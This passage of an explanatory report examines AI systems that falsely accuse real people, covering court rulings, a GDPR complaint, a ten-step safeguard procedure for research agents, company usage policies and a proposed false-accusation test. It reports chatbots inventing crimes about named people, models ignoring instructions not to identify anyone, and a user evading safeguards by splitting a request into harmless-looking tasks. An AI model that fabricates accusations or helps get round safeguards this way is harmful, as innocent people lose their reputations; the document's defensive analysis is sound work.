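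Courts have also ruled in cases against companies other than Google. In September 2025, Hamburg's regional court ordered xAI to stop spreading a false claim Grok had posted about the campaign group Campact (Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*). In May 2026, the higher court in Hamm ruled on false statements by a chatbot on a medical practice's website. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* counts this among the German rulings that hold companies responsible for their AI's output. The defendant used the chatbot to deal with its customers, so its position was much like that of someone who runs a research agent. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) notes that the Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which could set a rule for the whole country.

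### Arve Hjalmar Holmen and the duty to be accurate

The Munich court could not apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, because the plaintiffs were companies and the GDPR protects only individuals. An individual such as the Aachen doctor can rely on it.

The GDPR requires an organisation to keep the personal data it processes accurate, and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors without delay. People can ask for a correction, and the organisation normally has a month to respond. If it refuses, they can complain to a national regulator, which can order changes and impose fines. They can also sue for compensation.

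Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, but it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. ChatGPT seems to have invented an accusation about the right person rather than confused him with someone else.

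In March 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI with the data protection authority in Norway, which applies the GDPR. The group argued that a small warning about possible mistakes doesn't satisfy the GDPR's accuracy requirement. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the false output, adjust its model and pay a fine. By then ChatGPT had begun searching the web for information about people and no longer called Holmen a murderer, but noyb argued that the false information might remain inside the model.

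The GDPR's duty of accuracy would suit people who find an accusation before anyone else does, because it applies even if no one else has received the accusation and the person has lost no money. Holmen might well have lost an American defamation case unless he could show that another person had received the answer.

Correcting a language model is much harder than correcting a credit file, though. A credit file has an entry for each person, which a clerk can change. A model produces an answer about Holmen from patterns learned across its training data, so there may be no single entry to correct. If the mistake comes from combining two web pages during a search, as it probably did with the doctor, the model itself may not contain the error. The company would then have to change how the system chooses and combines pages.

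### Damages, removal or a lasting correction

Someone confused with a criminal may want compensation, removal of the false answer and some assurance that it won't return. No single route reliably provides all three.

| Route | Compensation | Removal | Preventing a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| American defamation suit | Potentially large, but the plaintiff must prove fault | The company may act voluntarily; courts are reluctant to restrict speech before trial | The risk of another lawsuit |
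| Arbitration, as in Battle's case | The same damages as in court | The arbitrator can make an order for that person | Outsiders may never learn what the company agreed to do |
| German injunction | None without a separate claim | A court can act within weeks | A fine for each violation, paid to the state |
| GDPR complaint | None from the regulator; a court can award it | The regulator can order it | The regulator can demand changes to the system |

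The Aachen doctor got a court order within six weeks of learning about the false answer, while Keene's case had reached only an amended complaint seventeen months after his first warning to Google. For a doctor looking for a new job, a quick order may help more than damages several years later. Neither remedy could have come in time to save MacIsaac's concert.

Even a company that wants to comply can't easily tell whether a correction has worked, because an AI system may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a false claim of a conviction still appears in one answer out of 50. Someone who repeats the search 20 times has about a two in three chance of never seeing it. A tester would need about 150 searches to have a 95% chance of catching it, and a differently worded question could still produce the error.

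Blocking a name, as older versions of ChatGPT did with Brian Hood's, also removes true information. The newer Overview in the Munich case was better because it kept the warning about the dubious business and included a caution against confusing the publishers with it.

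## Safeguards for agents that link evidence to people

A court order can correct an accusation only after it is made. To prevent one, an operator can require a research agent to complete ten steps before anyone outside sees a name. Researchers have tested some of these steps at least in part, professionals in other fields already use several more, and one is a new suggestion. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, so the table gives a judgement about what each step would probably have done on its own.

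| Step | Basis | Would have stopped | Would have missed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask whether the user needs a name | Partly tested | Grok naming Michael Mallinson to curious users | Jalil Richardson, since police did need to know who sold the car | Users must explain themselves, and some will lie |
| 2. List every plausible candidate and "none of these" | Partly tested | The summary that confused Ashley MacIsaac with a man who shared his surname | Angela Lipps, the only candidate police are known to have had | More searching, and a list of innocent people to keep private |
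| 3. Refuse matches on a name or face alone | Borrowed from credit reporting and police rules | The alert about Sergio Ramirez | Vladimir Stepanov, who also matched in age and initials | Loses people about whom little else is public |
| 4. Trace each source to its origin | Borrowed from open-source investigation | The tweet that seemed to confirm Sunil Tripathi's name | Richard Jewell, whom the FBI really did suspect | Slow, and sometimes impossible |
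| 5. Have a separate agent try to clear the candidate | New | Kimberlee Williams's arrest, since her posts placed her in Oklahoma | Tripathi, whose whereabouts nobody knew | More computing, and more searching through an innocent person's life |
| 6. Name nobody below a threshold set by the harm of a mistake | Partly tested | The accusation against Mustapha Kharbouch, based on a resemblance | The Korean researchers whom two models confused with high confidence | Loses correct names |
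| 7. Show a reviewer the evidence before the agent's verdict | Borrowed from forensic science | The arrest of Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller than the suspect | Richardson, whom the buyer also picked out | Reviewers' time |
| 8. Require approval to publish or submit anything | Borrowed from newsrooms | The false tip to Philadelphia police | The "Bag Men" front page, which a newsroom produced | Delay |
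| 9. Ask the person for a reply | Borrowed from journalism | The article about Scott Shambaugh's motives | Robert Dillon, whose denial did not prevent his arrest | Delay, and a warning to the guilty |
| 10. Keep a log and correct every copy | Borrowed from credit reporting | Google's alleged repeat of James Keene's life sentence | MacIsaac's cancelled concert | A store of accusations that could leak |

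### Deciding whom to consider

The agent starts by asking what the user wants to do with a name. A doorbell camera's owner, for example, may only want an insurer to pay for a scraped car, and the video may be enough. If the user doesn't need a name, the operator should switch off the agent's people searches. An instruction not to identify anyone is less reliable because some models ignored one in tests, and most of those guessed badly.

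If the user does need a name, the agent opens a separate file for each candidate and records where every fact came from. This makes it harder to attach one Daniel Reyes's conviction to the other. The agent also opens a file for "none of these", with an estimate of how likely it is that the right person isn't among the candidates. Offering that option isn't enough by itself, since many students in the staged-theft experiment picked an innocent person despite having a similar option. Search tools should also return every matching record. When researchers made the simulated shop's search tool do this, agents made far fewer wrong changes to customers' accounts.

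Step 3 requires a second detail that doesn't follow from the first. A witness picking the face-search software's candidate from a lineup doesn't count. Neither does a name that came from the face search, because any face the search returned would have led to some name.

### Checking sources and looking for an alibi

The agent looks for the earliest copy of each claim, groups the pages that derive from it and counts each group as one source. If it can't find out how the first person to make a claim could have known, it should give the claim no weight. This rule means ignoring even genuine anonymous sources, such as the one who told the *Star Tribune* that Jonathan Ross was the shooter, because the agent can't judge whether to trust them the way a reporter who knows them can.

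The second agent looks for evidence that the candidate is innocent, such as an alibi, differences in height or tattoos, or other people who fit equally well. It should not see the first agent's reasoning, which could lead it into the same mistake.

No well-known experiment has measured how many false accusations this would prevent. In the nearest evidence, the two Claude models that compared author records both made the same wrong match, so agreement between models is not enough to rely on. But those models had the same task and evidence, and neither was trying to prove the other wrong.

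Suppose the first agent proposes 100 names, of which 10 are wrong. If the second agent rejects six of the wrong names and 5% of the correct ones, about 86 correct names and 4 wrong ones remain, and precision rises from 90% to about 96%. If the two agents tend to make the same mistakes and the second rejects only one of the wrong names, precision barely changes, and the operator still loses four or five correct names. The operator can find out which is happening by giving the second agent some names already known to be wrong.

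### Setting the threshold

How sure an agent should be depends on what a mistake would do. Let B be the benefit of giving the right name and H the harm of giving a wrong one, both compared with naming nobody. If p is the probability that the name is right, giving it does more good than harm on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × H, which means p > H / (H + B)

If naming the wrong person does as much harm as naming the right one does good, the confidence threshold for naming someone is 50%. That might suit a private list of people for a reporter to look into. If the harm is 19 times the benefit, the threshold rises to 95%, and at 99 times it is 99%. Nobody can measure the harm to a stranger's reputation that precisely, but if an operator writes down the ratio, other people can dispute it.

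High thresholds rule out many correct identifications, up to two thirds of them in the matching tests by Lermen and colleagues. Their web agent had no adjustable threshold, so an operator would have to add a confidence rating. Current agents' ratings may not be good enough for this, because in the largest test, even the names that the six strongest agents gave with high confidence would not have met a 99% accuracy threshold, although every person in that test had a page on the web.

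The available counts of abstentions are also hard to interpret. When the web agent tried to identify 33 scientists, Lermen and colleagues counted its 22 "refusals or abstentions" together. A model may refuse because its safety training discourages the request, but it should abstain when the evidence is weak. An agent that mostly refuses can look careful in a test and then name the wrong person when somebody rewords the question.

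Publishing an accusation of murder might require 99.9% accuracy. To show this accuracy with 95% confidence, an agent would have to name about 3,000 people in a row without a mistake. Until an agent has done this on realistic cases, its operator should treat such names only as leads, however confident the agent appears.

### Review, publication and correction

At step 7, the reviewer first sees the trace and the evidence about each candidate, with the candidates in random order and without scores. The reviewer writes down who fits, if anyone, before seeing the agent's answer. This is meant to reduce automation bias. Some forensic laboratories similarly have examiners record what they see in a trace before they look at a suspect's sample.

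Software should enforce the approval at step 8 by withholding the passwords and permissions that the agent would need to post, send an email or submit a form. The reviewer should approve the exact text, because otherwise the agent could add a claim about the person's motive after the reviewer had approved only naming them.

Before asking for a reply, the reviewer should decide which answers would stop publication and how to check them, because asking achieves little if no answer could change the outcome.

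The log should record everywhere a name has been stored or sent, including the agent's own notes and any other agents that received it. If the name turns out to be wrong, the operator sends a correction to each place. The operator should also leave a note that the claim is false, because an agent whose notes are only deleted may find the same rumour again later. The operator can't correct most copies that strangers have made.

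### A trial run on the Steve Grove case

Suppose that on the evening of 7 January 2026, a user shows a research agent the Facebook post that paired the invented face with the name Steve Grove, and asks who the man is. The post, which Thompson quotes, told readers to demand Grove's prosecution and gave a phone number. A user who only wants to make that call doesn't need a name, because a prosecutor can investigate an officer the public can't identify. The agent would explain this and stop. It would continue for a reporter, who has a better reason to ask.

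The agent lists the newspaper publisher, the gun shop owner in Missouri, anyone else it finds named Steve Grove, and "none of these". It starts by treating "none of these" as by far the most likely, because it has no reason yet to think the officer is called Grove. It then rejects the publisher, who matches only in name and state.

The shop owner has roughly the right name but lives in another state, so only a likeness to the picture could connect him to the shooting. The agent compares the picture with the bystander's video, in which the officer keeps his face covered, and finds that the mouth and jaw can't have come from the video. Anthropic's developer guide *Vision* warns that Claude can't determine whether an image is AI-generated, so the agent should not judge the picture by appearance alone.

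The picture traces back to the requests to Grok on X that PolitiFact described, and the name to posts that give no source. According to Misbar (2026), Renée DiResta suggested that the name came from a search for the invented face. If she is right, the name and the face are a single, worthless clue. Even if she is wrong, the name has no known basis.

The second agent finds that one Grove runs a shop in Missouri and the other runs a newspaper, which doesn't rule out either man. But Kristi Noem had already announced that a car had dragged the same officer in June, and nothing connects either man with ICE or with such an incident. The evidence that either man is the officer is far below any sensible threshold, so the agent abstains.

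The agent's report would state that no reliable source has named the officer, that the face is partly invented, and that the June incident is worth following up. There is no name for anyone to review, publish or ask about, so the agent goes straight to the log. KPBS (2026) reports that the picture and the name began circulating late on Wednesday and had caused an "outpouring of anger" by Thursday morning. An agent asked the same question on Thursday would find many more posts naming Grove, but the log would show that the name had no known basis the night before.

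This looks easier in hindsight than it would have been. A real agent might not find the video, or might treat the shop owner's military service as corroboration. The reporter would also not have had a name by the end of the evening. But the *Star Tribune* found Ross through the June incident the next day, so looking into that incident would have been a much better use of the reporter's time than looking into either Grove.

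### What AI companies allow

AI companies already restrict some of this work in their rules for users, which include Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which covers Grok. None of these four policies sets a standard of evidence for naming someone.

| Company | Identifying people | Accusing people | Human review |
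|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bans tracking people by face recognition without consent, and unmasking anonymous people to harass, surveil or harm them | Bans misleading information about a person | Required for recommendations in areas such as hiring and credit |
| OpenAI | Bans live biometric identification in public places, and profiling people from private information without permission | Bans defamation | Required for high-stakes actions in areas such as employment and law enforcement |
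| Google | Bans tracking people without consent, and using biometrics without any consent the law requires | Bans harassment and violating people's rights | Required for automated decisions that seriously harm someone's rights in high-risk areas |
| SpaceXSI | Bans stalking and doxing, with no specific rule on face recognition | Bans defaming people, showing them in a false light and fabricating evidence | Bans high-stakes automated decisions about people |

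These rules change often. OpenAI's took effect on 20 November 2026, and ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, has saved five versions of Anthropic's.

Anthropic's ban on unmasking people depends on the user's purpose. Many who named Tripathi thought they were helping to catch a bomber, and could have argued that they didn't intend to harm an innocent man. Anthropic also exempts journalism that serves none of the prohibited purposes. It is stricter about police work. Users may not have Claude even suggest whom to investigate, although Anthropic can agree to different terms with government customers. OpenAI can approve law enforcement uses.

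The review rules come closest to step 8. OpenAI's rule covers "submissions" that materially affect people in areas including law enforcement, so it would probably apply to an agent's tip about a murder. Anthropic's rule would require a qualified person to check an agent's recommendation to reject Daniel Reyes for a job. Neither company's list clearly includes an article like the one about Shambaugh. But Anthropic holds users responsible for what their agents do through browsers and other tools, so an operator using its models couldn't simply blame the agent.

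Companies can also build restrictions into their products. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude refuses to name people in images. OpenAI adopted a similar restriction in 2023 for GPT-4V, an early model that could interpret pictures. In OpenAI's own tests, the model refused such requests more than 98% of the time. Under OpenAI (2025)'s rules for model behaviour, its models should withhold private information about people even if it is available online. For example, a model may give out a mayor's office phone number but not the mayor's personal one.

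These measures mainly protect privacy, but a false accusation can consist entirely of public information. The other Daniel Reyes's conviction was in the news, so an agent could wrongly attribute it to the applicant and cite a genuine article, without recognising a face or revealing a secret.

Refusals also leave gaps. A model that won't recognise a face may still read a name badge in the photograph and search for the name. Users can also split a request into tasks that each look harmless. Lermen and colleagues explain that Li got around the models' safeguards this way when matching the interviewed scientists to their papers.

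Grok's maker added a restriction a week after the shooting in Minneapolis. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that the company had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The announcement didn't mention removing masks. SpaceXSI's later ban on fabricating evidence may cover a user who presents an invented face as real, but the ban applies to users and doesn't prevent Grok from generating such a face.

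Face recognition may also reach ordinary consumers through glasses. In June 2026, WIRED found code in Meta's AI app for an unreleased feature called NameTag, which seemed designed to identify people seen by the company's smart glasses. *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) reported that the feature did not appear to be switched on and that Meta described its work as exploration. Meta removed the code a day after the discovery, according to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026). If glasses like these displayed a name beside a stranger's face, the wearer would see the identification before any evidence for it.

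### A test for false accusations

Most existing tests ask how often an agent finds the right person. A test for false accusations should count the innocent people it names per 1,000 queries. It could use fictional people in a closed copy of the web, so that mistakes harm nobody and the testers know every fact about everyone. The queries would be of four kinds:

- **Ordinary cases.** The right person is there to find, and nobody else fits closely.
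- **No true match.** The right person has left no trace, but several innocent people fit some of the clues.
- **Near-duplicates.** Two people share a name and several other details. In some cases a careful search can tell them apart, and in others the only right answer is to abstain.
- **Planted rumours.** Many pages accuse an innocent person, and all of them derive from one post. Some falsely add that police have confirmed the name.

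An innocent person counts as named if the report accuses them directly, or if it puts their name or picture beside the crime so that a reader would infer the accusation. The "Bag Men" front page would count. Testers should report wrong names in the agent's private notes separately from those it publishes or sends. They should also check what the agent claims about people it identifies correctly, since it might add a conviction that the fictional person doesn't have.

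Operators could adjust the result to fit the queries they expect. In this invented example, the same agent works for a recruiter and for a website that answers questions just after an attack:

| Kind of query | Chance of naming an innocent person | Recruiter: queries → innocent people named | After an attack: queries → innocent people named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2% | 900 → 18 | 50 → 1 |
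| No true match | 10% | 50 → 5 | 500 → 50 |
| Near-duplicates | 8% | 40 → 3 | 50 → 4 |
| Planted rumours | 20% | 10 → 2 | 400 → 80 |
| Total | | 1,000 → 28 | 1,000 → 135 |

An agent that never names anyone would make no false accusations, so testers also have to report how many people it names correctly. They would need about 3,000 queries without a false accusation to show with 95% confidence that an agent names fewer than one innocent person per 1,000 queries. To make the same claim about each kind of query, they would need about 3,000 of each.

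The same test could show which of the ten steps are worth their cost. Testers would run an agent with the whole procedure, then rerun it with a different step left out each time. If removing the second agent made no difference to the results, operators could stop paying for it.

An agent tested on fictional people may notice that they are fictional and behave more carefully than usual. A smaller test with volunteers on the open web, like the one in Switzerland, would help check for this.

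### Objections to the procedure

Caution can protect wrongdoers. Federal officials refused to confirm Ross's name, and if reporters had needed that confirmation, the officials could have kept the public from learning who shot Good. The procedure doesn't require official confirmation, and the court records would have counted as evidence. The threshold also falls when a correct name would do more good. If the harm of a mistake stays at 19 and the benefit of a correct name rises from 1 to 4, the threshold drops from 95% to 83%. But the calculation should count only the benefit of the particular step. If police can act on a private lead, publishing the same name may add little.

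Some guilty people will still go unnamed, and asking a suspect for a reply can give them time to move stolen money. An editor may therefore have to secure the evidence before contacting the suspect. When an agent abstains from naming someone, it should report that it lacks evidence, so that nobody can cite the abstention as proof of innocence.

Human reviewers may also approve names without really checking them. A prosecutor and a judge had both reviewed the case against Lipps. Anthropic requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" certain recommendations, but it doesn't explain how an operator can tell whether that happened. The operator could plant cases with known wrong names in the queue and count how many the reviewer approves, while software keeps them from leaving the system. Ten planted cases would be too few, because a reviewer who wrongly approved four of them might have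 a true error rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. With 100 cases and 40 wrong approvals, the range would narrow to roughly 30% to 50%.

Reviewers also need enough time to check each name. Someone who has to check 200 names in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. Operators should use software to reject name-only matches and low-scoring candidates first, so that reviewers have time for the rest.

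Anyone who runs a freely downloadable model can skip every step, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Company policies don't bind someone using another developer's model on their own computer, and no procedure will stop a person who wants to ruin somebody's reputation. Other people can still refuse to pass the accusation on. Police can require a contact for each tip, newspapers can check a name before printing it, and social media companies can remove posts that accuse private people without evidence.

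Most of the organisations in the earlier cases weren't trying to evade safeguards. TransUnion, Google and the police departments operated openly, and someone could sue them or change their rules. If careful operators adopted a procedure like this one, a plaintiff could cite it as evidence of what reasonable care involves. An operator who had skipped every step would then find it harder to call a false accusation unavoidable, if the plaintiff could identify them.
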